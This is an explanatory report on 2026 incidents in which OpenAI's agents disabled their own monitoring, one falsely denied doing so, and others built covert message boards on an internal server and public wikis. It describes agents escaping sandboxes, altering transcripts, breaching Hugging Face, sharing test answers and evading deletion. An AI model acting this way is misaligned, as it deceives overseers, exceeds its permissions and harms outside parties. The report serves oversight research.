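OpenAI monitors the agents that write code inside the company. In October 2026 it disclosed in a blog post that two of them had weakened this monitoring while carrying out ordinary tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) summarises the post, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company didn't count the incidents among its most severe.

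The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and may have mistaken the alerts for prohibited messages. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off. It hasn't established whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

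For oversight, the cause matters less than the fact that the agents could do it. Any agent that can edit the code controls a monitor that depends on a setting in that code. The same is true of many logs. For example, changing one environment variable turns off tracing in the Agents SDK, and a coding agent with access to the configuration could do this as easily as a person. Operators can avoid this by running the monitor and storing the logs somewhere the agents can't write to.

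The false denial also shows a weakness of human relays. The programmer had only the agent's answer, much as a person relaying "all green" has only the coder's message. A record that the agent couldn't alter would have shown whether the answer was true.

Gaps in monitoring can also make an operator's statistics look better. An unmonitored run produces no alerts, so a company that only counts alerts would see fewer and might conclude that its agents were behaving well. It could find the unmonitored runs by comparing its list of monitored runs with an independent record, such as its bills for computing time. A published number of alerts means little without the share of runs monitored and the share of alerts investigated. Readers also can't calculate a rate from two known cases and "several" others unless the operator reports how many jobs its agents ran.

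OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, since Reid and colleagues found that real-world data on agent failures is scarce. Public databases mostly contain dramatic incidents, and companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures they discover and contain themselves. A company that has published no such cases may have had none or may not have looked for them.

### What the law requires

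The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements. Under the Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must log events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must also be designed so that people can oversee and interrupt them, and so that those people stay aware of automation bias. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

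The Act doesn't specifically mention messages between agents. Its logging rule covers events that help identify risks, and a handoff that changed a decision about a job applicant could reasonably count as one. But a company could comply by logging only the system's inputs and final decision, which would leave out the agents' messages in between. Most teams of coding agents, including the shop's, would fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

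Private standards can be more specific. Reid and colleagues recommend recording the full chain of actions and handoffs, including intermediate results. They note that AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires this kind of logging from companies that adopt it.

### Whether anyone reads the logs

None of this documentation can show whether people use the records. A product may keep the full text of every message for months without anyone opening it.

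Some recent features are designed to reduce the need to read transcripts. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen that lists all of a user's background sessions and shows which are working, which have finished and which need an answer. The user can check it at a glance and step in only when a session needs them. That is a sensible way to manage ten sessions at once, but a session can go wrong without needing an answer. The shop's coder, acting on the tester's bad advice, would appear as working and would ask for attention only if it reached a permission prompt.

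An organisation can check whether its records are useful by testing the people who are supposed to use them. Reid and colleagues suggest sampling finished jobs and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. The organisation would then measure how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, how confident they felt and how many handoffs they missed.

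## Investigation of the message board OpenAI's agents built, May to July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to work out what its agents had been writing to each other for more than two months. The agents had turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, and hundreds of them used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff came across parts of this activity several times before anyone understood it.

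Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period, including what the company's staff saw and decided. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

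OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, so no person had ever relayed messages between them. The incident can't show how much a human relay would have caught, but it is an unusually well-documented example of agents turning a shared store into a direct channel.

### The first board, May to early July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. The agents all used the same login, which let them write files as well as read them, so they could leave notes for each other without breaking into anything.

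On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note on Artifactory asking for a copy. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board.

In the account that follows, bold type marks the points at which people saw something.

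In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team decided. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in July still didn't know about the board or what it meant.

In June the agents began using the board to coordinate with each other. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, gained administrator rights on the server. They shared commands, results and passwords with one another.

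On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Port sweeps are fairly normal in hacking tests, so this one may have looked harmless.

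**Staff rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July.** The agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the server. They took it offline, withdrew the shared login from new runs, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and switched to a clean copy. The switch erased the message board as a side effect. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

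The responders had dealt with a break-in on a server, but not with agents that were inclined to exchange messages and had learned that they could use a package server to do so.

### The second board and the break-in

OpenAI then started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Within a day, some of them were leaving messages on the rebuilt server.

The board that most agents came to use began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed that other agents could see the names of folders it created on the server. It created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

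Over the next few days, agents used leaked passwords and a series of security flaws to get out of their sandboxes, and some altered parts of their own transcripts.

On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data. Another agent did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. By 13 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

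OpenAI doesn't mention any staff noticing the attack while it was under way. The attack slowed because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face had detected it largely with its own AI. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

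At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that finding the passwords was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible.

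The second board had been running for about eleven days when the alert came, and the first data had leaked from Hugging Face eight days earlier.

### Why the sightings didn't add up

The team in May saw agents communicating, the responders in June saw them communicating and probing the network, and the responders in July saw a compromised server. Apparently nobody had seen all three. Someone who had might have asked whether the agents would do the same thing again on the new server.

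Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the sightings in May and June as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond faster. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the incident, and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents.

The decision on 27 June matters most for oversight because people let the run continue even though the monitoring tool had worked. They had read the alert and correctly identified the cause, and they made the decision at a review point.

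### What the agents wrote

About 1,200 agents used the second board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents posted an average of nearly 600 messages and files an hour, day and night, almost five times as many as one person could read at 30 seconds each. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by wording and found that a little over half shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests.

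The agents soon developed conventions for names and replies. An agent typically named itself after its task, so the one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack. Agents began their messages with "zz" because the tool they used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages first. When the main list grew too long to read comfortably, one agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, and others copied the idea.

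They also had words for managing shared work. An agent that posted HOLD wanted the others to wait, VETO blocked a proposed action, STOP halted work, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular file or job. This message comes from an agent that was coordinating the attack:

> please_HOLD_swarm_I_prepare_safe_exfil_reply_zz_MAILBOX_JAN183411

In the message, an agent asks the others to wait while it prepares to copy the data out safely, and to reply in its mailbox. "Exfil" is short for "exfiltrate," which means to take data out of a system without permission. According to OpenAI, the data was a dataset related to ExploitGym, and another agent reasoned that it should respect the hold and wait for a go-ahead.

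These rules worked some of the time. In one case, a file that several agents depended on had disappeared, and its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a backup but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It announced a countdown and uploaded the backup when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it. A different agent proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. The board also had complaints about agents that ignored requests to pause.

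On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents had, in effect, built their own review points, and at least one was useful. An agent with access to someone's email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get access. The vetoing agent had itself found the Hugging Face passwords and used them to get the first data out. This shows that agents can restrain each other, but here the restraint depended on what each agent considered unacceptable.

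Most messages consisted of abbreviated English and technical terms. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, even with very little context, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Wijk and colleagues found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding material, so here too, people could see an exchange but not necessarily understand it.

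### How the goals spread

In an ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve hidden data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag without solving the task. But some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They shared this conclusion on the board, and it became the reason for most of what followed, including large projects to deceive the scorer.

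The agents' break-in at Hugging Face was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check their method. They could have passed by submitting the flag.

A person who knew the set-up could have corrected this false belief in one sentence, but the agents would also have learned from the correction that they could cheat. The belief resembles the outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiments, which spread through whole teams because no agent knew it was outdated.

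One especially influential agent had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much bigger computing budget, and it took over its predecessor's notes on 9 July. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. It acted as an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it, and a reviewer who read only its messages would have learned a lot about what the board was for.

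To find out why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues had a model label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign an agent several reasons.

| Reason | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain passwords or infrastructure to share | 66 |
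| Explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Do work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to learn something useful for their own task, and only about a fifth gave helping others as a reason.

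The agents' wish to help is much clearer in their other projects. Some of their experiments could succeed only if an agent risked its own task, and several volunteered. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another reminded it of the promise and argued that its task was lost anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent weighed fairness against a "gut" reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, and appears to have agreed.

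Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded it was allowed. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate each other, because they didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

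Refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

Among about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six in which an agent considered reporting what was going on to a person, and none went through with it. One reasoned that there was no user to notify, and another that reporting wasn't its task. Some took their concerns to the message board instead. This suggests that a human relay would also give an agent with doubts somebody to tell, though it is impossible to know whether these agents would have said anything.

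### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams. It gives them an official collaboration tool for starting helper agents and exchanging information with them, and working together tends to earn a higher reward. OpenAI believes the models carried this habit over to situations where they had no such tool.

Unauthorised communication between agents usually began by accident. An agent would save a note in a shared system, either as a reminder to itself or to test how the system worked. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were using the system, and reply. When this helped the agents complete their tasks, training reinforced it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Some of that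 training took place while the first message board existed.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more computing to spend on reasoning were also more likely to find and use the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so it rarely gave up.

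This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and comparing how often each improvises a channel. Wijk and colleagues couldn't experiment on the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, and their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The link with impossible tasks has stronger support, although an agent with an impossible task also spends longer looking around, so it has more time to find the board.

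### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted the security team to the early activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first leak of data, early on 11 July, the alert would have come before any agent posted the Hugging Face passwords.

The claim is believable because the agents openly described what they were doing in their reasoning. When one of them discovered the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" A monitor that read only that agent's transcript would have had plenty of evidence, unlike the monitors in the collusion experiments.

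There are reasons for caution, though. OpenAI is judging its own system on a case it already knows well, and it had used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation. If the current system benefited from this, it may do worse on a different kind of incident. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the system raises false alarms, which would affect how seriously staff took an alert. Staff would still have to decide how to respond to an alert, and the one on 27 June came two weeks before the breach.

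OpenAI had also turned off several safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do without them. In preliminary experiments, the automated reviewer that OpenAI offers with its coding agent flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recordings it checked. Adding the coding agent's usual software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. On this evidence, the danger is greatest in internal testing, where a company may run its most capable models with the fewest controls.

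### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI agreed with the outside investigators on seven questions covering which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, how they collaborated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the benchmark contributed. It didn't ask them to assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned improvements. The agreed dates excluded the events of May and the agents' break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report.

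Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings.

Critics object that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. The company chose the scope, could edit the result, and will decide whom to invite next time. The critics would prefer something closer to an air-crash inquiry, in which a neutral body has full access and controls what it publishes.

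The investigation's history supports the case for broader access. After two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. A third visit brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and over 90% of the activity on the board. The researchers discovered only then that agents had successfully altered some of their records. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the researchers back, but the third visit depended on its choice to do so.

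The investigation's narrow scope matters for oversight because OpenAI is the only source for what its staff saw in May and on 27 June, and for what they decided. What the company disclosed is probably accurate, since it had little to gain from revealing that its staff had let the run continue. But nobody outside OpenAI has asked those staff why they did.

Even with full access, three people couldn't have read the material in the six days they had. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen access to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding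 description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second opinion, another AI reviewer suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved it.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Any company that replaces human reviewers with models could face the same problem. Having a model from another developer read the same material might reduce the risk.

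### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and isolated its sandboxes more strictly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

Before the incident, OpenAI didn't monitor every training and test run in which models could use tools. It now requires this for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. The monitoring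 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models.

The most important change may be the new default. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under a rule like this one, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the run going, and the alert was correct. The rule still leaves time for a lot to happen, since agents sent hundreds of messages an hour on the second board from the start.

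Some of the changes directly address communication between agents. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to train models to be more wary of what they read in unverified channels. The company is clarifying who has the authority to stop a run and building a way to end one automatically if the people on call don't respond.

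Under the new rules, high-risk runs can't reach the internet, directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some tasks need. When it published the technical report, OpenAI was also developing tools to find and stop test runs anywhere in the company. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of runs involving Astra, a model it was preparing for release, remained paused until they met the new security requirements.

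## Agent messages found on public websites

While some of OpenAI's agents were leaving notes on its internal package server, others were posting messages on the open web. Anyone could read these messages, but for about three months nobody outside the company seems to have realised what they were. The outsiders who worked it out in late August 2026 could study the messages without OpenAI's permission, but they had no access to the agents' transcripts.

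### The message board on DSEWiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents left about 18,000 posts on DSEWiki and a few other wikis, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and three co-authors published on 4 September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 names. DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that any visitor could edit, and it had received only 20 edits in the past decade.

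The agents were doing timed web searches, usually with five questions per task. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of over 43 minutes without knowing what would come next. After that it had very little time for each answer. In *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, Cornelißen (2026) found limits as short as 13 seconds. Later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so they needed the answers that earlier agents had posted.

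On 16 June, an agent calling itself GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 reported that its third question was about Nevada, that it had 17 seconds, and that the answer was 20,369. Another agent soon confirmed that it had received the Nevada question too and answered instantly. Anyone who knew that the agents were taking a test would recognise this as cheating. The messages contain abbreviations, but they are much easier to follow than the ones on the package server.

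Agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found older sites that the restrictions didn't fully cover. They posted lists of useful links on DSEWiki from 24 May, but didn't start writing to each other in large numbers until 16 June. This fits OpenAI's account that such channels on its own systems begin with notes that other agents happen to find.

The published counts differ because they measure different things. The figure of 18,000 covers six wikis. The data the researchers released publicly contain 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DSEWiki.

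The surviving messages may make the agents' writing look more readable than it was. DSEWiki keeps old versions only of edits longer than 64 characters, so some shorter notes are lost, and very short notes would be the most likely to contain private shorthand. The researchers were also searching for text they could recognise as the work of agents.

### A person who could delete the messages

Unlike the package server, DSEWiki had a moderator. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. That was nearly three weeks before the first known visit from an OpenAI address.

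The clean-up soon fell behind. Cornelißen reports that the moderator deleted pages by hand every evening but managed about 100 a day at most, while agents were adding about 400. The agents created 4,584 pages in all, compared with the 2,640 that people had written since 2001. On 19 June, one agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

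The moderator could read and delete anything the agents wrote, as a human relay could, but a relay would have read each message before the next agent did. A wiki publishes messages at once, so an answer that is useful for only the next 20 minutes has already been used by the time somebody deletes it in the evening. A relay would probably also have known what the agents were supposed to be doing, whereas the moderator saw a page of Nevada statistics as spam.

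Since 4 September, editing DSEWiki has required a password from Helmut Leitner, who hosts it. This adds a check before publication but ends 25 years of open editing.

The "ZZZ" trick resembles the "zz" that agents on the package server put in front of their messages, and *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the wiki as the origin of that habit. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since each group had its own reason to use the letters. They put a message at the top of a list on the package server and delayed a message's deletion on the wiki. The researchers also believe that the two groups of agents were separate. If the habit did carry over, it probably did so through training, and a monitor that read every message would not have detected the transfer.

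Willison raises a similar possibility, that so many agents found the same dormant wiki because training had taught the model where to look. Another possible explanation is that models tend to suggest the same places. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, which OpenAI didn't make, where agents in this position might be able to write, it suggested early wikis and soon named the software that DSEWiki's software is based on. But this tendency doesn't explain why the agents chose this particular site.

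### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, describes how researchers linked the posts to OpenAI. The edits came too fast for people to have made them, and the posters called themselves agents. About half used names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

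None of this is strong evidence by itself, because anyone can type a name and Azure has many customers. The visits to the site are stronger evidence. Addresses connected with OpenAI first appeared in the logs on 21 June. Agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki. The tests could have ended that week by chance, but a company with no connection to the posts would have had little reason to visit a dormant German wiki from so many addresses.

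OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

### What OpenAI knew and what it disputes

The public learned about DSEWiki 103 days after the agents' first post there and 75 days after the first visit from an OpenAI address. Seetharaman and Satter's sources say that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. The logs can't show who the June visitors were or whether they told their superiors.

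On 27 June, a day after the 33 addresses visited the wiki, on-call staff at OpenAI recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and let the run continue. Someone who knew about both message boards would have had more reason to worry, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the staff had heard about the wiki.

Von Arx doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Von Arx may be right, because the attack began more than two weeks after activity on the wiki stopped, and public attention might have made staff more cautious. But the people who made the decision on 27 June already knew that agents were exchanging messages, so a lack of information may not have been the main problem.

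OpenAI at first declined to comment on the findings because it hadn't seen the report. In a later statement, it acknowledged that its agents had written to "several internet sites", according to NDTV. It called this misalignment, meaning that the AI had not followed people's intentions, rather than a security breach. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI didn't say in the statement what it had known or when.

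The company disputes several other claims:

- Four people told Reuters that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI says its legal team did not discourage one.
- An outside security researcher described the agents' tampering with the website as attempted hacking. OpenAI disagrees.
- Critics say that OpenAI should have disclosed the wiki earlier. OpenAI replies that it had nothing to do with Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident.

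The last reply is consistent with the researchers' view that different agents were involved. It doesn't explain why OpenAI left the wiki out of its 31 August letter to members of Congress. Mowshowitz points out that the letter answered a list of questions, including one about such incidents.

The European Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but won't say when. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. The United States has no comparable requirement for cases like this one. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with its first six reports.

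### Other websites

Once the DSEWiki posts were public, other people searched for similar ones by looking for identical strings of text, matching usernames and the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the work of six sets of investigators. Their counts differed, but all the investigators the reporters spoke to had found more than ten additional sites. The reporters couldn't verify every claim.

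| Where | What investigators found | Support |
|---|---|---|
| DSEWiki | Over 13,000 edits in the released data | Public edit history; OpenAI confirmed the incident |
| Wikipedia and other Wikimedia services | Unpublished edits and notes about tasks | The site owner's own investigation |
| A school chemistry wiki | Close to 30 edits with links for other agents | Outside researchers; no reply from the owner |
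| Text-sharing sites | Over 100 messages about the Iowa task | Outside researchers |
| Vanderbilt University's link shortener | Database queries in a public log of visits | Outside researchers; no reply from the university |

The last three rows are unconfirmed, but probably not hoaxes. Messages that date from May to July and match text on DSEWiki would be hard to explain as imitations, because hardly anyone knew about DSEWiki then. A match on subject alone is weaker evidence. Volunteers were still finding new sites on 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

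The Vanderbilt case shows that a site needs to offer very little for agents to leave messages on it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and that their queries ended up in a public log. A person checking that website for messages would have looked at the news page and found nothing unusual.

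The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its findings on 5 October. *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) describes them as showing that OpenAI's agents tried to edit Wikipedia pages, and that agents that were probably also OpenAI's left notes about their tasks on a shared notepad. The notes did not appear to lead to any coordination. This case is useful because searches for message boards tend to find the ones that agents successfully used to communicate. Agents can evidently leave notes where others could find them without a communication channel developing.

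### How many channels nobody has found

Von Arx's group counted 23 previously unreported sites with credible traces of agents, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. Ecologists have a way to estimate the size of a population from two such lists. If one list has n₁ entries, the other has n₂, and m entries appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁·n₂ / m

The number of sites on both lists isn't public. If it were 15, the estimated total would be about 28, and if it were ten, about 41. But the formula works only if the two searches were independent and every site was equally easy to find. These investigators were following the same clues, so they would tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones. If the longer list included every site on the shorter one, the formula would give 23, wrongly suggesting that no sites were left to find. Any estimate from these lists is therefore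 probably too low, and none would include channels that don't resemble DSEWiki.

Outsiders also can't calculate what share of agents posted messages, because they don't know how many agents had the chance. If each of the 3,700 names belonged to a different agent, the share would be over 90% if OpenAI ran 4,000 agents on these tasks, but under 1% if it ran 400,000. The number of agents that posted is also uncertain, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

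The agents' reasons are just as hard to establish. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could read an agent's reasoning and see that it knew an action was outside its task, but the wiki contains only what agents chose to post. The agent that made the "ZZZ" page knew that something was deleting pages. It wrote of a "cleanup/deletion sweep", which could be the work of a person or a program, so it isn't clear whether the agent thought it was evading human oversight. OpenAI presumably has the transcripts that could settle this.

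### Moltbook

Agents also write to each other in public with their owners' approval. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had over 150,000 registered agents within three days. By then it was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, far more than one person could read.

Fortune (2026) described the conversation as ranging from impressive to nonsensical to frightening, and asked whether the site was a glimpse of the future or a marketing stunt. Much of the activity was less social than it looked. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, at intervals that suggest a common operator, and one spam account produced 5,839 nearly identical posts. Conversations also lost coherence quickly as threads got longer.

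Readers often can't tell whether an agent's public message was its own idea or its owner's. Gizmodo describes an agent that complained publicly after Wikipedia banned it. Its owner later said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, and Gizmodo adds that many Moltbook posts came about in a similar way. An analysis of 370,000 posts on a social platform for agents concluded that an individual agent's visible actions don't show whether it was acting by itself or on its owner's orders.

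People's influence seems to fade as agents reply to each other. One estimate for Moltbook gives it a half-life of 0.65 replies, which would leave about a third of the original influence after one reply and an eighth after two. So an owner may decide what an agent posts but have little control over the discussion that follows.

Ideas can spread widely on such platforms. In the 370,000 posts, mentions of what agents can do spread from one community to another with an R₀ between 1.26 and 3.53, above the outbreak threshold of 1. But mentioning a capability is much easier than acquiring it, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a harmful instruction would spread.

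Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when nobody steers them. DSEWiki is better evidence of this, because OpenAI apparently didn't want its agents to post there.

### Monitoring beyond approved channels

A company that monitors only the channels it set up for its agents would have missed all the traffic on DSEWiki, even if it read every message in the mailboxes and every handoff in the trace. The shop's planner, coder and tester could also leave each other notes in a public bug tracker, and a person relaying their official messages would not know.

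Each post was still an action by an agent, so a monitor that reads agents' actions or reasoning could have caught it on any website. OpenAI could also have counted how often its agents contacted each outside address. Agents made around 13,000 edits in one week to a wiki that had received 20 in ten years, a spike that would stand out even if nobody read the edits.
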